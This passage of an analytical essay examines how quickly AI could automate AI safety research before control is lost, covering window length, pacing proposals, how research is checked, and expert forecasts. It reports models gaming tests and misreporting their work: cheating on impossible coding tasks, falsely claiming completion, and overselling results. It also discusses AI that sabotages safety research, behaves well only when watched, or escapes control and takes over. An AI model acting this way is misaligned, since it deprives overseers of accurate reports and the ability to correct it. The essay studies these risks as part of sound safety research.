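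Patel also doubts that AI will be as good at the parts of research that are slow to check as at those that are quick to check. A company can score thousands of small training runs automatically, but it can try only a few runs near the size of its largest model. Greenblatt agreed that decisions about large experiments are the most likely bottleneck. Companies can study smaller models and apply the lessons to larger ones, with some loss of performance, and Greenblatt thinks they already do. But if a full-size run took three months and each had to wait for the previous one's results, a company could finish only four in a 12-month window.

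Patel's remaining doubt affects when the window closes more than how fast research goes. AI might improve enormously at research and still be ineffective at running a company or persuading a president, because developers have little data on either. Greenblatt expects AI to learn unfamiliar jobs as it goes. In an hour, current models can understand a large body of code about as well as a person who has spent a few weeks on it, though not as well as someone with two years' experience. If Patel is right, the window could stay open for some time after research has sped up, which would be good for safety research because the AI would already be an excellent researcher. This would be less reassuring if a model can escape human control through hacking, a skill that developers can train and test automatically.

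Many economists expect slow change for a more general reason. As Cotra describes their view, electricity, computers and the internet didn't raise growth in the richest economies above about 2 percent a year, and every new technology has run into delays that its supporters didn't foresee. This is better evidence about the whole economy than about the window, which could open and close inside a few companies before much of the economy has adopted the technology.

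Patel has since changed position. According to Mowshowitz, by mid-November Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, though many others remained skeptical of the faster forecasts.

### How much labor arrives, and when

Suppose an AI workforce doubles every three months. This is a little faster than the tenfold annual growth in effective compute, which amounts to a doubling about every three and a half months. Over a window of 12 months the workforce grows 16-fold. If one unit of labor is what the starting workforce does in a month:

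labor = window length in months × (G − 1) ÷ ln G

G is the factor by which the workforce grows, and ln is the natural logarithm. Over 12 months with a G of 16, the total is 65 months of work by the starting workforce.

| Months | Workforce at the end (start = 1) | Labor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 4.3 | 7 percent |
| 4 to 6 | 4 | 8.7 | 13 percent |
| 7 to 9 | 8 | 17.3 | 27 percent |
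| 10 to 12 | 16 | 34.6 | 53 percent |

More than half the labor arrives in the last three months, and faster growth would concentrate it further. Greenblatt estimates that six years of progress would produce 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times faster, which would increase thinking capacity 4,000-fold. If that happened in 12 months, capacity would double every month and half of all the labor would arrive in the last month.

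The effect of a shorter or longer window depends on what closes it. If the window closes because AI becomes uncontrollable at a certain level of ability, faster progress shortens the window without reducing the growth within it. If it closes on a particular date, a shorter window also means less growth.

| Length of window | Labor if the workforce always grows 16-fold | Labor if it always doubles every three months |
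|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 32 | 13 |
| 12 months | 65 | 65 |
| 18 months | 97 | 273 |

The middle column is probably the better guide, because how hard AI is to control depends on its level of ability. Under that column's assumption, labor is proportional to the length of the window, so the 18-month end of Cotra's range gives three times as much labor as the 6-month end. If the doubling time were constant, it would give about 21 times as much.

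The late arrival of labor makes the work harder to trust. The newest models do the work in the last quarter, and people have had the least time to study them. These models are better researchers than earlier ones, and better at hiding bad work if they are misaligned, but the number of people who can check their work barely changes. If people could review a tenth of the AI's output at the start of the window, they could review only 1/160 of it at the end, even if each piece took no longer to check. Cotra describes companies having to choose between checking everything, which slows the research down, and trusting the AI, which gives it the power to take over.

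The last month's work would also come too late to use if it takes a month to turn a finding into a change in how the company trains or monitors its models. In the 12-month example, that month accounts for 22 percent of the total labor. Wiblin worried that a company might spend the first months debating whether to move its AI workers to safety. A three-month delay would waste only 7 percent of the labor but a quarter of the time, which is a serious loss for research whose steps have to be done in order.

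### Proposals to lengthen the window

AI developers began asking for ways to slow down in 2026. Scientific American reported that in June Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, loosely modeled on intermediate-range nuclear missile treaties. The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, released on July 28, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the signers as employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives. A few days later Willison (2026) put the number of signers at 1,324.

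The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the statement as a request for the ability to slow down if necessary, and notes that the signers disagree with one another. The signers want governments involved because competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so it wouldn't lengthen the window by itself, though the tools it asks for could.

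In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. He thought current models were useful to study, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. That extra time would double or triple Cotra's 12-month window. It would also double or triple the labor if the workforce grew by the same total factor over the longer window as over the original one.

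In November, Amodei proposed a speed limit under which a company that trained a frontier-advancing model would have to wait before using it to make later models more capable. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) took as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

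According to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the wait covers only research meant to make future models more capable. A safety team could apparently use the new model from the first day, so the rule could raise safety's share of the best AI labor as well as add time. The added time depends on how often new models appear. If a 12-month window included four new frontier models, waits of 14 days would add at most about two months, and waits of 60 to 90 days at most 8 to 12 months. The real gain would be smaller, because older models would continue the restricted research during each wait.

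The timing of a wait matters more for labor than its length. In the 12-month example, holding the workforce constant for 14 days at the start of the window would add less than 1 percent to total labor. The same 14 days at the end would add 11 percent, and 60 to 90 days at the end would add 50 to 75 percent. But a wait at the end also means running the largest and most capable workforce for longer, which prolongs the problems of trusting it. Lotz reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei's essay, an evolving cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Such a cap would also extend the window at a high level of ability.

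Critics on different sides have objected to these plans. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A slowdown that binds everyone equally tends to protect whoever is ahead. This is a good reason for governments to set the limits, which Amodei also wants, but it doesn't show that the limits are a bad idea.

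Others think the plans are too weak. Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Companies can still act alone on a small scale. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

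Cotra would go much further than 60 to 90 days and make the transition at least ten times as long, but would prefer slow improvement throughout to a ten-year stop. Stopping would risk a sudden jump when development restarted. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year during a two-year stop, developers would restart with almost seven times as much, and the window could then be shorter than if they had not stopped.

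## Why empirical and conceptual research should speed up by different amounts

The totals so far rest on the assumption that an hour of AI research labor is worth the same on every problem, which is unlikely. AI researchers could be excellent at running experiments on a model but mediocre at judging what the results mean for the next model. Carlsmith's argument for such a gap starts from the link between checking work and automating it.

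### Why automation depends on checking

Developers need to check an AI's work at two stages. While building the AI, they can use a reliable check to reward it for good work, or to try different tools and instructions and keep whatever helps. Once the AI is doing research, they need to check its findings to decide whether to act on them.

When checks on an AI's work are weak, Carlsmith expects several kinds of failure. The AI may learn to tell its judges what they already believe. It may cheat, for example by getting around a program's automated tests without fixing the program. Its judges may also be unable to evaluate its work. These failures can happen even if the AI has no hostile intentions and is capable of expert research, so ability alone doesn't determine how much useful research people get.

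Work that aims to improve a number is the easiest to check. For example, people who train language models track how badly the model predicts text, and they can see at once whether that score fell. Capabilities research, which aims to make AI stronger, has many scores like this. Safety research has some too, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks.

Ordinary experimental science is harder to check. Biologists can't use a score to decide whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data or what to try next. Scientists have still made a great deal of progress that experts agree on. Carlsmith credits this to experiments, which keep correcting people's ideas, and to formal methods such as mathematics, where people are fairly good at telling whether an argument is right. Fields with less of either tend to struggle. Economists, for instance, often can't run controlled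 experiments.

In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are typical examples, and disagreements in both last a very long time. In safety research, conceptual work includes describing how AI could become dangerous, setting overall strategy, and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

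Whether research counts as conceptual here depends only on how it is checked, so work that requires a lot of conceptual thinking may not count. Carlsmith's example is relativity, a major conceptual advance that physicists could test with mathematics and observations. A question can also move from conceptual to empirical. Researchers discussed AI that deceives its developers as a theoretical possibility for years before models were good enough to experiment on.

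Much safety research looks like ordinary science, but unlike biologists, safety researchers can read and change any part of the model they study, and their experiments run at the speed of computers. Most of these experiments need little computing power. That could change if the initial training of large models produces systems that plot against their developers, because researchers would then have to repeat that expensive training in many different ways.

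So the argument predicts a large speedup for empirical safety research and a smaller, less certain one for conceptual research. Carlsmith doesn't treat the second prediction as certain, and there are reasons the conceptual speedup could be larger. Models in early 2025 were already better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates, and an argument doesn't have to wait for an experiment to finish. AI also only has to match the best human experts, and philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* uses ease of checking as one of several factors to score research areas, which the next section covers.

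### Checking the work and checking the worker

A reader can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by learning enough physics to follow it, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or by looking into who wrote and reviewed it, which Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. Most real judgments mix the two. For example, a detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing one. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be very weak evidence.

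Researchers can skip much of the process check with human colleagues, because they usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to get things right. They may not have this reason with an AI, so a reviewer who can judge a colleague's paper may not be able to judge a similar paper by an AI.

People can use AI to help them evaluate AI output, an approach called scalable oversight. They might split a difficult judgment into easier ones, or have two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Nobody knows how difficult a judgment these methods can support. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with help from AI debaters. Expert-level safety research should be easier to judge, because the human judges can be experts.

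Checking the process means asking whether an AI that does good work where people can check it will also do good work where they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on level 1 problems and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. They can also look for signs of deception in the AI's internal workings or written reasoning. The less people can judge a piece of conceptual work directly, the more they have to rely on evidence like this.

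### Using experiments to make conceptual work trustworthy

Carlsmith's most hopeful claim is that people can use experiments to improve the ways they check conceptual work. If AI automates empirical research first, developers will have an enormous amount of labor for exactly that. The essay suggests several experiments:

- Keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the AI to reach the same results.
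- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI debates help those readers.
- Train an AI on data up to a certain date and grade its forecasts of what happened next.
- Build a simulated society, have an AI predict its future, and run the simulation to find out.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an "alignment MVP", an AI that safely matches the best human alignment researchers, without major new ideas that nobody can test. This plan isn't circular, just as building an AI that can do physics doesn't require its builders to do much physics. Somebody would still have to weigh all the evidence and judge whether the alignment MVP is safe to rely on, which is conceptual work.

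If the plan works, conceptual research speeds up later than empirical research. How much the delay matters depends on whether labor or time is scarcer. In the earlier example of a 12-month window with a workforce that doubles every three months, the first six months contain only 20 percent of the labor. Using them for better checks would leave 80 percent of the labor, but only half of the time, for conceptual work that often has to proceed one step after another.

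### Convincing research that is wrong

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute give reasons to doubt the hopeful step. They ask whether people could end up with a large body of convincing but wrong safety research even if AI doesn't deliberately sabotage it.

The concern is tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The lack of a clear standard isn't a problem by itself, since people can easily tell whether a photo contains a bus without being able to define a bus precisely. The hard cases include deciding what a test of a weaker model implies about a stronger one.

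Empirical research involves many conceptual decisions. An AI that searches a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to set up each situation and how to interpret the model's response. Automating the experiments therefore also automates some conceptual judgment, often without anyone checking that judgment separately. Chen and colleagues, whose agents beat experienced researchers at reducing known alignment failures, limit their claims for similar reasons. Their measures are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and the team did not test whether the improvements would survive extended further training on other tasks.

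Success on a checkable task also may not carry over to the real task. An AI trained to predict the results of today's honesty tests might learn what makes models honest, or only what makes them pass those tests. To find out, developers would need a way to grade the real task, which they don't have. The physics example has the same problem at level 3.

Researchers also have to combine the evidence from different papers. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose also that a safety paper would always be reassuring if the model were fine, and would be reassuring half the time if it weren't. Ten independent reassuring papers would cut the probability of a problem to about 1 in 1,000. If all ten rest on the same assumption and are either all right or all wrong, they count as one paper, and the probability is still 1 in 3. Bowkis and colleagues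 expect AI research to be especially prone to this kind of overlap, because copies of a model share their training and therefore their blind spots. Existing methods for splitting a judgment into parts don't handle the overlap well when people recombine the parts.

Mistakes in AI research may also be harder to spot than mistakes in human research. Training an AI to satisfy reviewers leaves in place the errors that reviewers don't notice. Some errors are unlike human errors, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an AI testing a model might give a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

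Scientists usually find their mistakes eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and relativity changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a developer could release a dangerous system based on a mistaken safety assessment before anyone found the error.

Bowkis and colleagues support part of this with data on current models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. This shows that models misreport their work under pressure, but it is weaker evidence for undetectable errors, since testers detected these. The rest of the case is an argument about what happens as the work gets harder to check. It seems sound as a warning,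 but it doesn't include an error rate that a forecaster could use.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments similar to Carlsmith's. These would test AI on finished research projects too recent to be in its training data, and on questions that experts can judge but other people can't. The disagreement is mostly about how much confidence good results would justify. For example, a method might catch 95 percent of planted errors, but its success rate on errors that no one knew how to plant would still be unknown.

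In a later essay, Carlsmith says that philosophy, especially ethics, may be harder to check than other conceptual work. Forecasts can eventually be compared with what happens, and developers can test a safety argument on a low-stakes release, but no event shows that an ethical conclusion was right. Most of these philosophical questions can wait. Manipulation may be an exception, because people who do research alongside very capable AI need it not to manipulate them, and deciding what counts as manipulation in unfamiliar cases can take philosophical judgment.

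### The objection that ordinary science needs concepts too

A commenter on the 2025 essay thought it understated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual insight. When the commenter looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them, some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. According to the commenter, the shorter figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical cleared from the gap between cells and assuming that reabsorption had cleared it, when most of it had drifted away.

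A researcher who accepts only what tests can show would repeat both experiments, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is messy. It takes a conceptual insight to see that one experiment measured the wrong thing. If so, an AI that learned only from checkable results might be a poor scientist, and some well-known safety experiments may not measure what people think they do.

Carlsmith replied that having an idea is different from checking it. It takes insight to suggest that reabsorption takes longer than clearance, but biologists can then test the suggestion. He also argued that companies have a commercial reason to train this kind of insight, because they want AI that can do biology. The commenter roughly agreed about the incentive, and added that if today's training methods don't produce insight, they won't produce good ordinary science either.

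The commenter's stronger point was that a reader can usually check an idea that an AI says a paper has missed, but can't check an AI's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith saw this as a problem for every field, including the search for better model designs, and asked why it would be worse for safety. One answer is that a capabilities team that overlooks a better design loses some efficiency, while a safety team that overlooks a way for a model to deceive it may approve a dangerous model.

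This objection suggests that empirical research will speed up less than its easily checked results would lead people to expect. That would narrow the gap between the two kinds of research, but unfortunately the objection gives no reason to expect faster conceptual work.

### Distance from machine-learning engineering

Cotra expects AI to be weaker at work far from machine learning and software engineering, partly because of personal experience. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that friends who do machine-learning research all day were getting much more help from AI than Cotra was with grant decisions and emails. Quick feedback explains part of the difference. Developers can train a model on whether its code ran, and they can train it to write plans that readers like because a reader can approve a promising plan within minutes. It is much harder to train an AI to spend a year managing the thousands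 of people and robots who carry out the plan.

Cotra's rule and Carlsmith's give the same answer for most tasks, but different answers for mathematics. Mathematics is very different from software engineering, but people can check proofs, and Cotra thought AI might well turn out to be very good at it. Setting a safety strategy for an AI company is the opposite case, because it is close to machine learning in subject but very hard to check.

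Empirical safety research does well on both counts. Cotra said that a big part of safety research closely resembles machine-learning research, and that the friends getting large speedups were safety researchers. The report of speedups is an impression from one person's circle, and a later section covers measurements. Cotra was more worried about moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to grade new attempts.

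### If the AI has goals of its own

Everything so far assumes that the AI isn't working against its developers. If it had unintended goals, it would have a reason to protect them, and safety research is the work most likely to expose or remove them. Capabilities research poses less of a threat to those goals and might even give the AI more influence. The AI could then help much more with one field than another, even if a cooperative AI would find both equally easy to automate. Cotra described a possible outcome in which AI deliberately helps only with further AI research, and not with alignment or defenses against biological weapons.

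Checking also works better for capabilities research than for safety research. A bad training method usually produces a worse model, while a flaw in a safety argument may not be noticed until after a disaster. Reviewers also can't reject research that an AI chose not to do. And people learn less from an AI's behavior if it may be behaving well because they are watching, so they have to rely on judging its output, which is hardest for conceptual work. For this reason, Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting useful empirical or formal research from such an AI than about getting useful conceptual research.

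The size of this loss is very uncertain. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were plotting against their developers, and plausible that the first expert-level AI researchers would be similar if they arrived soon. An AI with its own goals might also deliberately put less effort into capabilities research, since a stronger successor might not share those goals.

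### What distrust costs

AI can slow safety research by being unreliable, even if it has no hidden goals. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling their work, skipping the difficult parts of large tasks and reporting that they had finished. They often seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks. Using another copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but the first copy's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer. Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that developers would greatly reduce these problems within a year for the kind of work he described, but thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree.

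Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats extra checking as a loss of speed. If several AIs have to check each result because nobody trusts a single AI's check, the effect is the same as having slower AIs. The paper also defines a tax, much like Cotton-Barratt's safety tax, as the ratio of the research effort needed to keep AI trustworthy to the effort needed to make it more capable. This ratio could be negligible or ten to one.

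When people do the checking, a single task speeds up by:

speedup = time a person would take ÷ (AI's time + people's checking time)

Suppose a task takes a person 10 hours and an AI half an hour, so that the AI alone is 20 times as fast.

| Time people spend checking | Speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 20x |
| 30 minutes | 10x |
| 2 hours | 4x |
| 4.5 hours | 2x |
| 9.5 hours | None |

Differences in checking time alone can therefore make the same AI speed up one kind of research 20x and another 2x. Faster AI barely helps in the lower rows. Even if the AI finished instantly, 4.5 hours of checking would limit the speedup to 2.2x.

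Some wrong results will get past the reviewers. If a fifth of the accepted results are wrong but harmless, useful output falls by a fifth. A wrong result that persuades a company to release a dangerous model does far more harm than wasting the hours that went into it, and a percentage discount on labor can't account for that harm. A forecaster who has already lowered the quality factor in the original product to allow for untrustworthy work would count the same problem twice by applying the discount again here.

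### The speedup of a mixed field

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup of a field that contains both kinds of work:

speedup of the whole = 1 ÷ (share₁ ÷ speedup₁ + share₂ ÷ speedup₂ + …)

Suppose that 70 percent of safety research, measured by working time before AI, speeds up 20x and the other 30 percent speeds up 2x. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 3.5 hours for the faster part and 15 for the slower, or 18.5 in total, a speedup of about 5.4x. If the slower part doesn't speed up at all, the total is 33.5 hours and the speedup is about 3x. Averaging the two speedups by their shares would give 14.6x, which is far too high.

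| Speedup of the 70 percent | Speedup of the 30 percent | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 20x | None | 3.0x |
| 10x | 2x | 4.5x |
| 20x | 2x | 5.4x |
| 40x | 2x | 6.0x |
| Unlimited | 2x | 6.7x |
| 20x | 4x | 9.1x |

If empirical work speeds up 20x and conceptual work 2x, conceptual work takes up 81 percent of the remaining time. Doubling the speed of conceptual work would then save much more time than doubling the speed of experiments, which is a good argument for spending early AI labor on better ways to check conceptual work.

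The 70 and 30 percent shares are illustrative, and the overall speedup is sensitive to them. With the same speedups for each kind of work, the overall speedup is 10.5x if conceptual work takes 10 percent of the time and 3.6x if it takes half. The true share is hard to measure, partly because the same people often do both kinds of work.

The formula also assumes that researchers need both kinds of work in fixed proportions and do them one after the other. The field will progress faster than the formula predicts if researchers can substitute many more experiments for one good idea, or think while experiments run. Tadepalli's model allows for some of this substitution. It is unclear how much is possible in safety research, because many more experiments may not help researchers decide whether the experiments measure the right thing.

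The speedups can also change during the window. Suppose AI speeds up the 70 percent of research that is empirical by 20x throughout a 12-month window, but nobody can trust its conceptual work for the first six months. If better checks then allow a 4x speedup on the conceptual 30 percent, the field makes about 1.5 years of progress in the first half and 4.5 in the second, for a total of six. If the checks never improve, the field makes about three years of progress over the whole window.

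## Expert forecasts of which research fields speed up first

AI might help some fields more than others because their work is easier to check, but fields also differ in how many chips they need, how long their tasks take, and how much companies want progress in them. A forum post from January 2026 weighed several such factors to forecast whether automated alignment research will arrive before takeoff. Its author spent about a week on the question and asked readers to take the conclusions lightly. The post is still useful because it separates ten parts of AI research, which most forecasts treat as a single block.

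The author asked in what order the ten fields will reach a 10x speedup, but not when. In one scenario, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 but alignment research only in 2032. In the other, safety researchers solve major problems in 2030 while capabilities research is still waiting for more chips. The choice of 10x was arbitrary, and the author expected roughly the same order for any speedup between 2x and 30x.

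### Ten fields and seven factors

The five safety fields are interpretability, AI control, dangerous capability evaluations, alignment theory and scalable oversight. Interpretability studies the internal workings of models. AI control looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could, for instance, carry out a serious cyberattack. One of the five capabilities fields is agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

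The author scored each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores where AI should be able to speed up the field more easily. The author based these scores on skimming papers and reading AI-written reports about the daily work of each field. Google Scholar counts helped with the score for available data, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated ten papers per field for how much insight they required. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then scored every field on every factor. The final scores are weighted averages, with five parts for the author's judgment and three parts for the AI models.

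Each field's total is a weighted average of its seven scores. The table shows the totals alongside the two most heavily weighted factors.

| Field | Type | Ease of checking | Limited by labor more than by chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Training and running efficiency | Capabilities | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
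| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

The capabilities fields average 6.45 and the safety fields average 5.21, so the author forecast that most capabilities research will speed up first. Pre-training is the exception, because it needs so much computing power.

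The table breaks down the 1.24 gap between the two groups by factor. The weights and scores come from the post, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labor more than by chips | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
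| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |

The two largest factors nearly cancel out. Capabilities research is much easier to check, but safety research needs far fewer chips. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the compute bottleneck, which economists have not been able to measure. If the bottleneck's weight were about 5.4 instead of 2.5, the two averages would be equal.

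### Testing the score for alignment theory

Alignment theory comes last because it is hard to check and depends on insight:

(1.0 × 2.12 + 1.5 × 1.50 + 0.2 × 3.00 + 2.5 × 1.38 + 2.5 × 10.00 + 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 1.88) ÷ 8.6 = 34.76 ÷ 8.6 ≈ 4.04

The terms follow the order task length, insight, data, checking, chips, sabotage and incentive, and 8.6 is the sum of the weights.

The following test is an illustration and not part of the original forecast. Suppose alignment theory became about as easy to check as most capabilities work, so that its score on that factor rose from 1.38 to 8 and nothing else changed:

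(34.76 + 2.5 × 6.62) ÷ 8.6 ≈ 5.97

That change alone moves alignment theory from last to fifth of the ten fields and to first among the safety fields, just ahead of dangerous capability evaluations. A score near 8 is reasonable for questions that researchers can state as theorems, since AI now writes difficult proofs that a computer can check, but it is much too high for deciding which theorems would make an AI safe.

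The jump also depends on adding the factors together, which lets a low need for chips make up for being unable to tell good work from bad. Alignment theory gets 25 of its 34.76 points from needing hardly any chips. Multiplying the factors, with a weighted geometric mean, is probably closer to how research works, because one very low score then greatly lowers the field's overall score. With that method, alignment theory starts at 2.67, and the same improvement in checking raises it only to 4.46, behind interpretability, AI control and dangerous capability evaluations. Better checking would still help alignment theory a great deal, but the field would no longer rank first among the safety fields.

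### Weaknesses and objections

The author was unsure of the weights and the scores. The model also leaves out how easily a task can be divided among many workers, where human work slows the process, the effects of partial automation, and whether researchers would move between fields. Stronger AI might speed up every field almost at once, in which case the order would matter little.

One commenter objected that human-level AI may well not be plotting against its developers, and that without sabotage, safety research might keep up with capabilities research. The author had already halved the weight on sabotage for that reason. Removing sabotage entirely gives 5.40 for safety and 6.34 for capabilities, so capabilities still scores higher.

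The same commenter's point about long tasks is harder to answer. Once AI can do most tasks that take a week, developers will have to give a new model longer tasks to learn whether it is better. Capabilities researchers would have to wait for those results or find a quicker substitute measure, while much safety research could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours. The commenter exempted pre-training, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text, and efficiency work, which holds ability constant. Lowering the checking scores of the other three capabilities fields to 4 to account for this objection would reduce the capabilities average to 5.93 and the gap from 1.24 to 0.72. This objection is probably the best reason to expect safety to lag by less than the post suggests.

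Another commenter proposed an eighth factor, the value of quantity over quality. Many mediocre ideas for improving pre-training are nearly useless, but AI control researchers can use thousands of mediocre examples of an AI trying to plant a security hole. The author agreed that this favors AI control, dangerous capability evaluations and data generation, but left it out of the model and did not think it changed the conclusion. The factor matters more for a forecast of labor, because early AI labor in the window would mainly add quantity, and the fields that can use mediocre work would absorb it best.

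### The survey on a threefold acceleration

Larger surveys have asked how much AI will speed up research overall. In a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold, two-year acceleration in the growth of effective compute before 2029. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the pilot's estimates of 20 percent for experts and 8 percent for superforecasters.

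The forecasters also gave estimates assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, but the experts' barely changed, moving to 20.5 percent. Apparently the experts either already expected such AI or thought something else would hold progress back. They did think a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Both groups thought post-training improvements were the most likely to accelerate and growth in physical computing power was unlikely to. This fits the ten-field model, which ranks post-training above pre-training.

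Only eight experts took part, and only five of them had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning. The participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

A forecast of 20 percent looks low at the end of 2026, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. The estimate compares the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before it, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A doubling at one company also falls short of a threefold acceleration sustained for two years. But the forecast runs until the end of 2028, and the pace surprised even people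 who expected fast progress. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published a model whose most aggressive version put the probability of the speedup they now infer at under 4 percent.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same group every month. According to its interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. Members of the public also take the surveys.

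LEAP came closest to comparing fields in its second round, in August and September 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts predicted that the share of papers involving AI would rise from 3 percent in 2022 to about 30 percent in 2030, and gave roughly that figure for physics, materials science and medicine. A paper can involve AI without any gain in speed, so these forecasts are only weak evidence of which field would speed up most. The tenth round, in June and July 2026, covered disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

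Where events have tested the panel's forecasts of AI ability, the forecasts have mostly been too slow:

- In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, so this means five solved.
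- In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by December AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 human hours with 80 percent reliability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed, as the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes.
- In the second round experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one, though formal validation could take several years.

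The third forecast may still turn out right because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's interview, gave only 2 percent for 2027 because of that rule, but 40 percent for 2030, twice the panel's median. A survey answer can be accurate because of a question's rules and still provide almost no information about AI.

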